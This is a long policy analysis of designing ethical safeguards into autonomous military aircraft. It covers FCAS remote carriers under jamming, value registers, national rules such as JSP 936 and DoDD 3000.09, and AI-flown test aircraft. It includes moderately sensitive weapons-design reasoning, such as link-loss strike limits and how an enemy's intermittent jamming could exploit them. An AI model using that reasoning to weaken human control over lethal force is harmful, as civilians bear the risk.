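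The same arithmetic is also a temptation. With the software check, raising *T* from 40 to 60 seconds would increase the risk only from 1.8% to 2.2%, so why stop at 40? The calculation counts only vehicles. It leaves out a child on foot, staff who come out with their hands up, and trucks whose crew has already left. The longer the gap, the more the villagers depend on the software and the less on the pilot, and this is what the duty question was meant to prevent. The team therefore keeps the limit of 40 seconds and enters two chains in the register:

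| Level | Protection of civilians | Protection of own soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | The human judgement behind a strike must still be current. | Jamming alone must not protect a lawful target. |
| Ethical value requirement | A strike may continue without a link only briefly, and only if the scene has not visibly changed. | The force shall finish an interrupted strike or replace it quickly. |
| System requirement | Without a link, the carrier shall not release a weapon if the gap would exceed 40 seconds or if its software detects a new vehicle. It shall detect at least 90% of new vehicles. | If neither condition applies, the carrier shall complete the strike. If it breaks off, a second aircraft shall be able to strike within three minutes. |
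| Test | Testers cut the link at random moments and send vehicles to the trucks in half the runs. One release beyond the limit, or a detection rate below 90%, is a failure. | Testers leave the scene unchanged and cut the link in the last 40 seconds. The system fails if the carrier breaks off in more than 5% of runs, or if the second aircraft is late in more than 5% of the runs that need it. |

The second aircraft is mostly an organisational matter. It makes the consequences of breaking off much less serious, since the camp waits three minutes for the next strike instead of 15.

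The next step is to identify threats. An enemy could switch the jammer off for a fraction of a second every half minute, which would make the carrier keep restarting its clock even though the pilot had seen nothing. As a control, the clock shall restart only after a new image has reached the pilot and the carrier has received a reply. The enemy could also fake the reply, so each reply needs a cryptographic signature.

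If testers see no late release in 300 runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1% (3 divided by 300), provided the simulator resembles the real battle. To show a rate below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 runs without a late release.

The flight home with a live missile, which the Airbus engineers had listed among their unsolved problems, needs a chain of its own.

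### Does the method change designs?

Most of the evidence comes from civilian products and from the method's developers. Across three case studies, each stakeholder named 16 to 19 values on average. For a Viennese telemedicine start-up, students found 54 ways the platform could harm values and 63 values it could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the method uncovers ten times as many harms as ordinary development. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) studied a digital toy, a food-delivery app and a telemedicine system, and found that the three theories led participants to identify more varied and original values, such as human contact.

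These studies count ideas, and a team with more ideas is less likely to overlook the school bus. But they don't show that the finished products did less harm. Engineers also have limited time to work through a list of 54 harms, and the most important one may be far down the list.

There is less evidence on the designs themselves. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated that the method would bring an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and said they would definitely use it again. This is one manager's impression, given in a debriefing with Spiekermann. To test the method convincingly, researchers could give the same task to several teams, only some of which use it, and have outsiders compare the resulting systems. For a remote carrier, the outsiders could run the designs through link failures that none of the teams had seen.

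Spiekermann and Winkler acknowledge the method's costs but give no figures. An organisation has to pay for value leads, workshops and the engineers' time. It may also have to drop a preferred supplier or build a component itself, and an existing product may need a different architecture. When the telemedicine company applied the method after settling its business purpose, its managers were less willing to change that purpose.

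FCAS was in a similar position. By the February 2021 workshop, France and Germany had been committed to a crewed fighter with armed carriers for more than three years. The method was applied too late to challenge that purpose but early enough to influence how a carrier behaves without a link, though it is doubtful that it did. Koch and Grohs's timeline ends with a new technology roadmap in July 2023 and leaves open whether the roadmap would put the panel's insights into practice.

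### "Do not build this"

In principle, value-based engineering allows a weapon to be rejected, not only improved. If it didn't, it would deserve some of the suspicion that critics directed at the panel. Koch's ten principles include a willingness to give up an investment on ethical grounds, and the ranking step provides an opportunity to do so because stakeholders must consider whether the system is good for society at all.

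The results depend heavily on who takes part. Executives help with the ranking, and Hofstetter and Verbovszky think the manufacturer's mission and legitimate economic interests must count. An arms company whose mission is to build combat aircraft is unlikely to decide against building one. For FCAS, that decision belonged to governments, and the panel had accepted from the start that the system would need a great deal of automation.

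Rejecting a single function is more realistic. In the link-loss case, the team could decide that a carrier without a link shall never attack a target that no person has confirmed, however valuable it is. Testers can check this by placing an unknown missile launcher in the carrier's path and jamming the link. The refusal and its reasons belong in the value register. Otherwise, an engineer updating the software ten years later may assume that nobody had considered the function and add it.

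Following the usual engineering standards does not oblige a defence contractor to keep such a register. In February 2026, ISO, IEC and IEEE published a new edition of their standard for defence programmes, *Systems and software engineering* (2026). It is Part 7 of the series in which value-based engineering is Part 7000, but the two have little in common. Part 7 lists what the US Department of Defense and other defence agencies can require of their suppliers, from risk management to disposal. None of its headings mentions ethics, and neither do the introduction and scope of the final draft, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025). The only other standard that is binding under that draft is ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the general standard for system life cycles.

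That general standard offers a way to connect the two, because Part 7 applies it to defence and an annex to Part 7000 explains how the steps of value-based engineering relate to it. A procurement official could therefore add the search for values to the stage where every defence programme already collects stakeholders' needs, and require the value register as a deliverable. But the official would have to write both into the contract.

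## Government rules that bind designers, 2020–2026

Procurement officials have fewer clauses to write if their ministry already requires ethical work from every programme. Several governments and alliances have issued such rules since 2020. The rules differ in whom they bind and when, and most importantly in whether anyone can use them to stop a project.

| Instrument | Who must act | When | Evidence | Who can stop the project |
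|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: JSP 936 (2024) | Defence ministry staff, with their suppliers | From the first idea of using AI until disposal | Ethical risk assessment, yearly assurance statement | An approver whose rank depends on the risk |
| United States: Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Sponsors of autonomous weapons | Before formal development and again before fielding | Design, tests, legal review | Three senior officials |
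| European Defence Fund (2021) | Companies that apply for grants | Before the grant agreement | The proposal and an ethics self-assessment | European Commission, by refusing the money |
| NATO's principles (2021) | Member states | Development and use | None prescribed | Each state for itself |
| Australia: *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021) | Project teams and contractors | From the start of a project | Checklist, risk matrix, contractor's plan | The customer, if the contract requires the plan |

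### Britain matches the approver to the risk

In June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence published the policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. Its five principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They are about as general as the headings of the ALTAI questionnaire. The 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, usually called JSP 936, turned these principles into duties for ministry staff. The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended practice.

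At the outset, a team rates the severity and likelihood of the ethical risks of each use of AI. It repeats the assessment whenever a material change affects the risk. The rating determines who must approve the use, regardless of the software's price. The team's own part of the armed forces or ministry can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a ministry-wide body such as the investment committee. Severe and critical risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers.

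The rating's weak point is that it counts only the risk that remains if all safeguards work as intended. In the launcher search, the invented recogniser raised about 20 false alarms among 990 harmless trucks. If the team assumes that operators reject 90% of these, two remain, and the risk may look moderate. If operators reject only half, ten remain, and someone too junior has approved the project. The team should have to test how well its operators reject false alarms before the rating counts them as a safeguard. JSP 936 recommends an independent ethics check for large projects but does not require one.

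Staff must halt development or use when a system presents unacceptable ethical risks, for instance because it is already causing severe harm. The rule doesn't specify which official gives the order. Because a design on paper rarely causes severe harm, withholding approval is the main way to stop a system in the early phases.

Every major defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all have done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* (2025). The officer must ensure that each AI project has proper ethical assurance. Once a year, the organisation's board must send the second permanent secretary a statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that an auditor could check. Britain also has an outside ethics panel, which is advisory, like the FCAS panel. It had met ten times by the time the ministry published *Laying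 the Groundwork* (2025).

### What a British design team has to show

Under JSP 936, a team building the software that labels the two trucks would have to identify everyone the software affects. This expressly includes the targets of military action, so the team would have to record the enemy staff in the trucks, even though they could hardly be invited to a value-based engineering workshop. The team must also assess the effects on each group, although the ministry treats unintended harm separately from the intended military effect.

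The team must also repeat the assessment for every mode and level of autonomy. If the carrier can switch from waiting for human confirmation to acting after a countdown unless a human vetoes it, the team can't assess only the first mode and add the second later as a software setting.

The part on traceability is the most useful for engineers. In ordinary software, a team can trace a requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. In machine learning this usually isn't possible, because nobody writes the line that recognises a launcher. The team must instead show that the training method and the data together meet the intent of the requirement. For the Pantsir, that could mean specifying how many training images show the launcher under a tarpaulin or on a German chassis. The team must also keep separate data for training, for its own tests and for verification by an independent team.

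The ministry places less weight on explanations than the builders of the Ethical AI Demonstrator did. It accepts that explaining an individual decision may be impossible and relies on testing to establish how risky the system is overall. This choice is defensible, given how little heatmaps have helped people in experiments. But a pilot may have to act on a label nobody can explain, so the tests have to cover the situation the pilot is in.

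The directive contains no list of forbidden systems. Compliance depends on how a system performs a function, not on the function itself, and the ministry thinks it much more likely that a concept can be made acceptable than that it can't. This gives little support to a team that wants to reject a function altogether, as in the link-loss case. Teams can also depart from requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk.

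Outsiders can't judge how strict the assessments are. The toolkit for them, Part 2 of JSP 936, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for project teams that work with the ministry. The ministry's ethics panel saw the toolkit in 2024, and the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe a first stage with a five-question template and a library of use cases, and a second stage in which projects with medium or higher risks consult specialists. The cover note to Part 1 calls many of its requirements an "ideal end state", because the supporting tools were still in development. The law firm Burges Salmon describes newer guidance that shows suppliers what evidence the ministry expects.

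The rules also apply to AI developed by other countries. Before British forces use it, the responsible officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy. In the joint fighter programme with Italy and Japan, this requirement could let Britain veto a partner's recognition software, or give the partners a reason to agree on tests before anyone writes the code.

### A review that depends on the weapon's modes

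The Pentagon adopted five principles for AI in February 2020: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. For weapons, the stronger rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy first issued in 2012. It now requires weapons with AI to be consistent with those principles, and it covers design and development as well as use.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the special senior review that most autonomous weapons need.

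A remote carrier that waits for the pilot to confirm the two trucks is semi-autonomous. If it strikes unless the pilot vetoes the attack within fifteen seconds, it is autonomous, even though the pilot is watching. A carrier that patrols a valley and strikes any launcher it finds is also autonomous. Supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden attacks are exempt. This avoids the problem that naval guns pose for a strict rule of one human action per attack.

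The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies only to those with no mode designed to work autonomously. An American carrier with the kind of software switch that Thomas Grohs could not rule out for FCAS would therefore need the review, even if the air force promised never to use the switch. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft loses its link, it must not select a target that an operator had not already selected. A carrier may still finish a confirmed strike, and the directive sets no time limit like the 40 seconds in the link-loss example.

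The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. It needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition taking the place of the one for research. At the first review, the sponsor must show that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon will stay within the commander's limits of time and place or else break off the engagement or ask the operator, and that there are plans for testing it. Lawyers must already have completed a preliminary review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also lists a requirement that applies to the cockpit, that trained operators find the interface "readily understandable".

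On paper, this is the strongest design-stage veto in the table because it comes before the main spending starts, but it may never have been used. After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense reported an official statement implying that no weapon had yet had to undergo the review. The outlet reasoned that either no weapon had met the criteria or those that did had received a waiver. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". Later statements were more ambiguous.

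The rules also leave a gap at the level of the whole force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the targeting cycle, or kill chain, as a weapon system in its own right. In a combat cloud, one program might find targets, another rank them and a third assign the missile, while a pilot confirms the result. Each weapon would still be semi-autonomous, even though software had done most of the target selection.

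### What still stands in Washington

In 2026 the Pentagon's leaders pushed to move faster on military AI. On 9 January its head, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy whose first heading is about accelerating military AI dominance (Department of War, 2026). That month he told an audience at SpaceX that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

On 5 June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that told agencies to adopt AI faster. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (2026), it also revoked some of the previous administration's restrictions. The memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023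 text is still the best guide to a designer's duties.

Whether an update would weaken them depends on its wording. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) favoured a limited revision. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was more worried. He wrote to Hegseth that a rapid change could endanger American and allied troops, and asked what would offset the risks if the change compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

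The military revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg report, the doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, but that describes present practice, whereas the reported passages concern future systems. Neither the doctrine nor the official's statement changes who has to approve a new weapon, but a programme manager who reads the doctrine will probably design for human monitoring (a human "on the loop").

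The softer rules have survived in a weak form. A 2021 memo set six tenets for responsible AI. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps. But four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use.

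Ten projects are too few to generalise from. Some were at an early stage, which may explain a missing requirement, but that is also when one is easiest to add. The division that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten approved posts. With more than 300 projects, each person would have over 100. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendation to deal with the understaffing but had not acted on it by 22 October.

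Congress may give the directive a firmer basis. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a framework for autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill. It largely follows the bill that Coons and Reed (2026), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, had proposed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes what it would require of each system:

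- human supervision, with a way to intervene or end the operation
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target

This list gives engineers much more to work with than the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". For example, the record of target selection would show whether a truck's label came from one camera or two. The draft would also write the existing review into law, so that a secretary could not drop it alone, and create a database of near misses. But it is still a committee's draft, and it will not bind anyone until both chambers pass it and the president signs it. The test office that would check these systems also faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

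### France and Germany reject a weapon that nobody planned

France's defence ethics committee published its opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons in April 2021. It distinguished fully autonomous systems, which could change their own rules and missions without human approval, from partially autonomous ones. The committee advised France to renounce the first kind and use the second only under conditions covering command, risk control, compliance, competence and confidence. People would set the mission and its limits in time and space, and the machine could not change them.

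In June, France and Germany proposed the same two tiers to the expert group in Geneva, in a joint paper that the FCAS Forum summarised for its October meeting. States would commit not to develop or use lethal weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command and control. For all other lethal weapons with autonomous functions, they would ensure compliance with international law, maintain human responsibility and sufficient human control, and take measures to reduce risks. The second tier explicitly covers development, so it applies to designers' work.

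The first tier would not have restricted FCAS, because neither carrier is completely outside a chain of command. The carrier with the fifteen-second countdown has a pilot and a commander, and an officer sent the carrier that hunts launchers in a valley. Christoph Marischka's complaint about a narrow definition of autonomous weapons therefore applies to the two governments as well as to the panel. The rules that mattered for the aircraft were all in the second tier, which still did not quantify "sufficient" control.

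The committee could only advise, and the joint paper was a proposal. German policy took the same position in the coalition agreement of late 2021, which rejected weapons entirely beyond human control and promised to work for an international ban on them. Only older institutions with broader tasks could have stopped a German contribution to FCAS. A steering group in the defence ministry reviews new weapons under Article 36, and the Bundestag's budget committee has to approve every arms contract above 25 million euros. When parliament released the money for the next phase of FCAS in June 2021, it could have asked for a value register in return, which would have had more force than anything the panel could write.

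### Money from Brussels and principles from NATO

Under the European Defence Fund's 2021 regulation, the EU does not fund lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selection and engagement decisions in strikes against humans. The Commission screens proposals with outside experts before it signs a grant agreement.

The wording leaves two possible loopholes. A carrier that can run with or without confirmation offers the *possibility* of human control, so the switch that would trigger an American review could help a European project qualify. It is also debatable whether attacking a truck with people inside counts as a strike on humans or on a vehicle. The condition didn't apply to the main FCAS project, because France, Germany and Spain paid for it from their national budgets.

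The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not bind designers of combat air systems. It draws on the same expert guidelines as the questionnaire that the Airbus engineers tried out. A company that makes software for recognising lorries on motorways may have legal duties under the Act that would not apply if it sold the software only to air forces. The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI gives developers methods for filling this gap, but it is advisory.

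NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The principles also apply to development, but the alliance left enforcement to each state. A NATO board has been working on a certification standard, which Britain supports. If the allies adopt one, it could help a shared combat cloud more than the principles have, because the German air force could then accept French test results.

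The allies currently use different terms for human control. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, compares the American wording with Britain's "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", and with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Giving the pilot a veto might meet one of these standards but not another, and no ally has published a test for deciding which ones it meets.

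### Three forms from Australia

Australia's defence scientists took a more practical approach. After a 2019 workshop in Canberra, Kate Devitt and colleagues wrote *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which the defence department released in 2021. It sorts the issues under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, and provides three tools. The invented entries on the right show how a team might fill in the tools for the carrier.

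| Tool | What it asks for | Entry for the strike on the two trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The military context, the decisions that the AI supports, the role of the operators, the experts consulted, and the methods of verification | "The AI proposes vehicles as targets. It does not estimate civilian harm. Two former pilots and a military lawyer reviewed the display." |
| Risk matrix | Each ethical issue, its level of risk, the planned action, the person in charge and the deadline | "Operator confirms a farm lorry. High. Plant false targets in the simulator trials. Head of human factors, before the design review in May." |
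| Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan | A contractor's formal plan for meeting legal and ethical requirements, for projects above a certain level of risk | "The contractor delivers all logs of wrong labels to the government's weapon reviewers every three months." |

The matrix improves on the FCAS white paper's list of open problems by giving each issue an owner and a date. In the white paper, nobody was assigned the question of where an armed carrier with a damaged engine should come down. The plan for contractors matters most for binding designers, because a customer can make it a contract deliverable and withhold payment until it arrives. It also gives the state early access to evidence for its own weapon review.

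None of the three tools sets a threshold, so somebody still has to decide beforehand which result would stop the work. A team could write "high" in the matrix, hold its trials, record that operators confirmed 30% of the farm lorries, and complete the form without making that decision. The method was also set out in a technical report, not in official policy. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) are official policy, and they apply from research and design through to decommissioning.

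### The talks in Geneva after November 2026

A treaty could require all these states to adopt similar rules. The CCW's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. The parties gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

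Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Under the consensus rule, any of the convention's 128 parties could have blocked the mandate. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. Supporters could take the subject to the Assembly, where a majority is enough, and write a treaty without the opponents. That treaty would bind many states that buy weapons but few of the powers that design the most advanced ones.

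The eleven guiding principles of 2019 therefore remain the only text on these weapons that all the parties have endorsed. A ministry that fixes an aircraft's requirements in 2027 can't wait for the expert group's recommendation, but its contract could oblige the manufacturer to reassess the design once there is an instrument.

### Do the rules cost a military advantage?

Opponents argue that binding rules slow forces down against enemies who accept no such limits. If Russia fields a carrier that fires on its own while Europe spends three more years on assurance, European pilots may die. The American targeting doctrine similarly cites adversaries' advances in AI as a reason full autonomy may become necessary.

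Slow approvals are enough of a problem that Hegseth ordered faster approval of defences against drones in September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (2026) lists the changes he wanted. The services may no longer repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

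But most of the obstacles the memo addresses are administrative, such as radio frequencies, network permissions and duplicate paperwork. The memo keeps the legal review of weapons and gives reviewers ten days once they have the information they need. This is stronger evidence that slow offices cause delays than that ethical requirements do. The senior review can hardly have delayed many weapons if none had gone through it. It might have led companies to avoid designs that would trigger it, but that effect is difficult to measure, and Hegseth's argument at SpaceX was about staffing and committee cycles in general.

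The effect of a review also depends on what it delays. A 90-day review would add 1.6% to the schedule of an aircraft that takes 15 years to develop. But if recognition software has a new version every week, the approved version would already be 12 versions old when it reached the squadron. Governments could address this by reviewing the limits within which updates may change the software, together with a set of automatic tests, and starting a full review only when an update exceeds those limits. JSP 936 is a step toward this because it ties reassessment to material changes.

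The enemy can repeatedly exploit rules that restrict each engagement, as with the cheap jammer in the link-loss example. The argument from military disadvantage is strong against these rules, and an honest designer has to quantify the loss. The argument hardly applies to duties to assess risks, keep records and plant false targets in a simulator, because they give the enemy nothing to exploit.

There is evidence that such duties help the force that accepts them. A test with friendly aircraft on unusual flight paths might have prevented the 2003 Patriot accident, and the *REBAR* trial caught a dangerous fault while the drone was still in a simulator. Six of the ten project officials in the GAO's survey said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, and a team that knows its risks can warn the pilots. JSP 936's cover note goes further, stating that ethical work delivers military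 advantage, but gives no figures. Nobody seems to have compared similar programmes with and without design-stage rules, so the sizes of both the benefit and the delay remain uncertain.

If a British officer has to be satisfied with an ally's recogniser before British pilots may use it, software without test records will take longer to reach those pilots, even if its maker finished it quickly.

According to the minutes of the FCAS panel's October 2021 meeting, potential enemies outside Europe do not follow the same standards, and this was no reason for Europeans to give up their own. This is morally sound, but it doesn't help a pilot decide what to do about the jammer. Ukraine's position carries more weight, because it is fighting such an enemy. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported that Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol in November, while Russia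 obstructed one. Ukraine may have several reasons to want such rules, including the hope that they will restrain Russia, though a protocol would not do that if Russia refused to join. Still, Ukraine did not regard binding limits as unacceptable, even though it has much to lose from a military disadvantage.

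## From a cancelled fighter to uncrewed aircraft in flight, 2024–2026

The joint FCAS fighter failed because the companies building it could not agree on who was in charge. In 2019, Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault Aviation agreed that Dassault would lead work on the fighter and Airbus would lead work on the remote carriers and the combat cloud. After Spain joined, Airbus represented two of the three countries, but Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, still insisted on effective control of the fighter, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*. The companies also quarrelled over intellectual property. France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Germany needed neither capability.

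None of the disputes Rinke reported when the two governments gave up the €100 billion project was about ethics. In November 2026, the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that at the start people had paid too much attention to the "ideological superstructure" and too little to organisation and contracts. He probably meant the politics of European cooperation, not the FCAS Forum. Still, the forum's work had a similar weakness, because it produced principles and a simulation but no documented contract clause.

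President Macron confirmed in July that work on the joint aircraft and its engine had stopped and that the combat cloud would continue. "What has been cancelled is the fighter, not the cloud," the Spanish technology company Indra told El Periódico (*España seguirá desarrollando una nube de combate*, 2026). Indra wants the cloud to work with any fighter, or with a ground vehicle. The newspaper listed the drones among the projects still in doubt. France is now developing its own fighter for 2040, but its air force chief expects to keep working with Germany on the cloud, according to UA.News' *France to independently develop Rafale successor after FCAS closure*.

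A cloud that serves any aircraft makes some ethical requirements harder to meet, such as the ten-second limit on the age of the image the pilot sees. The cloud's builders can promise to deliver the image in six seconds, but if France, Germany and Spain end up with different cockpits, they can't promise that each one will display it within the remaining four. Somebody would have to write the full ten-second limit into the interface between cloud and aircraft and make every manufacturer test against it.

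### Germany's choice

In June, Sprenger's *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* (2026) reported that the existing FCAS contracts end in 2026 and that the companies want the government to keep paying for a new fighter. Airbus and seven German companies, including the sensor maker Hensoldt and the engine maker MTU, formed a group called Team Gen 6. Pistorius has since ruled out a purely German aircraft. AviationPros' *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026) summarises an interview in which he said Germany could either join Britain, Italy and Japan in GCAP or let Airbus develop a fighter with other European partners. He expects to decide by the end of March 2027.

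Chancellor Merz would prefer GCAP, while Pistorius is also considering a partnership with the Swedish manufacturer Saab, according to UA.News' *Німеччина до березня 2027 року обере проєкт винищувача*. GCAP's aircraft is due in 2035 and a German-Swedish one in the early 2040s. But Italy may want Germany as an observer, with no role in designing the aircraft, rather than as an equal partner. Linnemann (2026), in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, cites a Financial Times report that the Italian defence minister had suggested observer status. The Italian government denied opposing German participation and called observer status a first step to full membership.

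Shephard Media's *Germany could secure greater influence through sixth-generation fighter partnership* argues that the slower option, working with Sweden and Spain, could give Germany more control over the programme's requirements, because GCAP's partners have already settled many of their arrangements. The article is about industrial influence, but the argument also applies to a requirement that no weapon leave a carrier without confirmation. Germany could include that requirement in the first specification of a new aircraft, whereas in GCAP it would have to ask three governments to reopen their existing specification.

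### The panel after the fighter

The last published minutes of the FCAS Forum date from March 2023, and Koch and Grohs's timeline of its work ends that July. It is less clear what has happened to the panel since then. Janes reported at its launch that it would last as long as the programme, but that no longer settles whether it still exists, because the fighter has been cancelled while the combat cloud is to keep the name FCAS.

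The unfinished work doesn't depend much on the fighter. An air force could use the demonstrator's recognition software and screen with another aircraft, and the missing user trial would be as useful for a German drone as for the FCAS fighter. However, Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE would have to find a new customer for the trial who cares about the results.

It is also unclear whether GCAP has a counterpart to the panel. Boursorama's *Avion de combat*, an AFP report from October 2026, covers GCAP's new funding of £4.6 billion, Canada's entry as an observer and Airbus's interest in joining. Linnemann and AviationPros discuss delays and the role of German industry. None of the three mentions an ethics panel or ethical requirements, but this is weak evidence that GCAP lacks them, because an article on industrial policy could easily leave them out.

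Britain brings its directive on AI and its defence ministry's advisory ethics panel, but these are national arrangements for military AI in general. A real counterpart would cover the shared aircraft, include outsiders from all three countries and publish its disagreements, as the FCAS Forum did. Germany could ask for one in its entry talks, and this would be a much smaller concession for the partners than a share of the engine work.

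### An AI at the controls

While Europeans argued about a fighter for the 2040s, other aircraft were already flying with the kind of software planned for FCAS. The first was the X-62A, a heavily modified American F-16. In 2023, AI flew it in mock dogfights against human-piloted F-16s, in a programme run by DARPA and the US Air Force's test pilot school.

The AI had learned by playing billions of simulated fights. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, it regularly beat human pilots in the simulator, but nothing there stopped it from overloading the airframe, so the team added the aircraft's structural limits before letting it fly. In the air, it began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. Kohler (2024) reported in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*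 that safety pilots on board could switch the AI off independently but never had to during the dogfights. The results of the fights are classified.

Kohler adds that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, a safety pilot on a collision course would have had 1.1 seconds to react. A person with a switch is a poor safeguard at that distance, so much of the safety must have come from the limits built in beforehand and the gradual approach to harder manoeuvres.

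A safety analysis for flying the X-62A in formation, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), restricts the test to clear weather and a fixed band of altitudes. Separate software prevents a collision if the neural network steers towards the other aircraft, and the safety pilot is the final safeguard.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of a more general method, the control barrier function. Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive as long as the aircraft is safe, for instance its height above a minimum altitude. The software then limits how fast *h* may shrink:

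dh/dt ≥ −α · h

If α is 0.1 per second (an invented value), an aircraft 500 metres above the minimum may descend at up to 50 metres per second, one 100 metres above it at up to 10, and one at the minimum not at all. On the X-62A, the software smoothly blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller. The software passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human flew the aircraft in these tests, so they don't show how well the method works with an AI pilot that has learned to fly close to the limits.

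This is a good model for ethics by design, because the engineers turned "don't crash" into a limit that software enforces and that a pilot can try to break in a test. The same method could keep an armed carrier out of a forbidden zone, but it can't determine whether the carrier should shoot. Kohler's account of the dogfights describes who could take control of the aircraft from the AI, but not who would have authorised a weapon.

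### A cue or a command

In May and June 2025, an AI agent called Centaur flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter on three test flights. The German defence company Helsing developed the agent, and Saab installed it on the aircraft. On the third flight, the Gripen E faced a crewed Gripen D at long range. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and signalled to the pilot when to fire simulated missiles, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). Johan Segertoft, who runs Saab's Gripen business, said the pilot was "still the commander of the aircraft".

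Published accounts of the flights differ on whether Centaur prompted the pilot to fire or issued the command itself. Saab's press release, reprinted in Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), states that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire". Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* states that Centaur "issued fire commands" and describes the person on board as a safety pilot who could take over. A pilot who receives a cue still decides whether to fire, but one who supervises a system that issues fire commands may only be able to veto them. The difference had no consequences in these flights because no real missile was fired, but an engineer who wants to reuse the software in an armed drone needs to know which description is right.

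In some runs, the testers switched off the data that the Gripen received from a command aircraft. These runs show whether the AI can fight using the Gripen's own sensors. They don't test what happens to human authority when a link fails, as in the example of the jammed carrier, because the pilot was in the cockpit. On an uncrewed aircraft, the same failure could cut off both the data and contact with the person who approves the shot.

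### Who authorised the Ghost Bat's missile

Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat has no cockpit, so every approval has to reach it over a data link. In December 2025 it shot down a target drone over South Australia, in a sequence described by its manufacturer (Boeing, 2025). An operator aboard an E-7A, an airborne radar and command aircraft, took charge of the Ghost Bat after take-off. A crewed F/A-18F fighter identified and tracked the target and shared the data with the E-7A and the Ghost Bat. The Ghost Bat moved into position, received authorisation from the E-7A, and fired.

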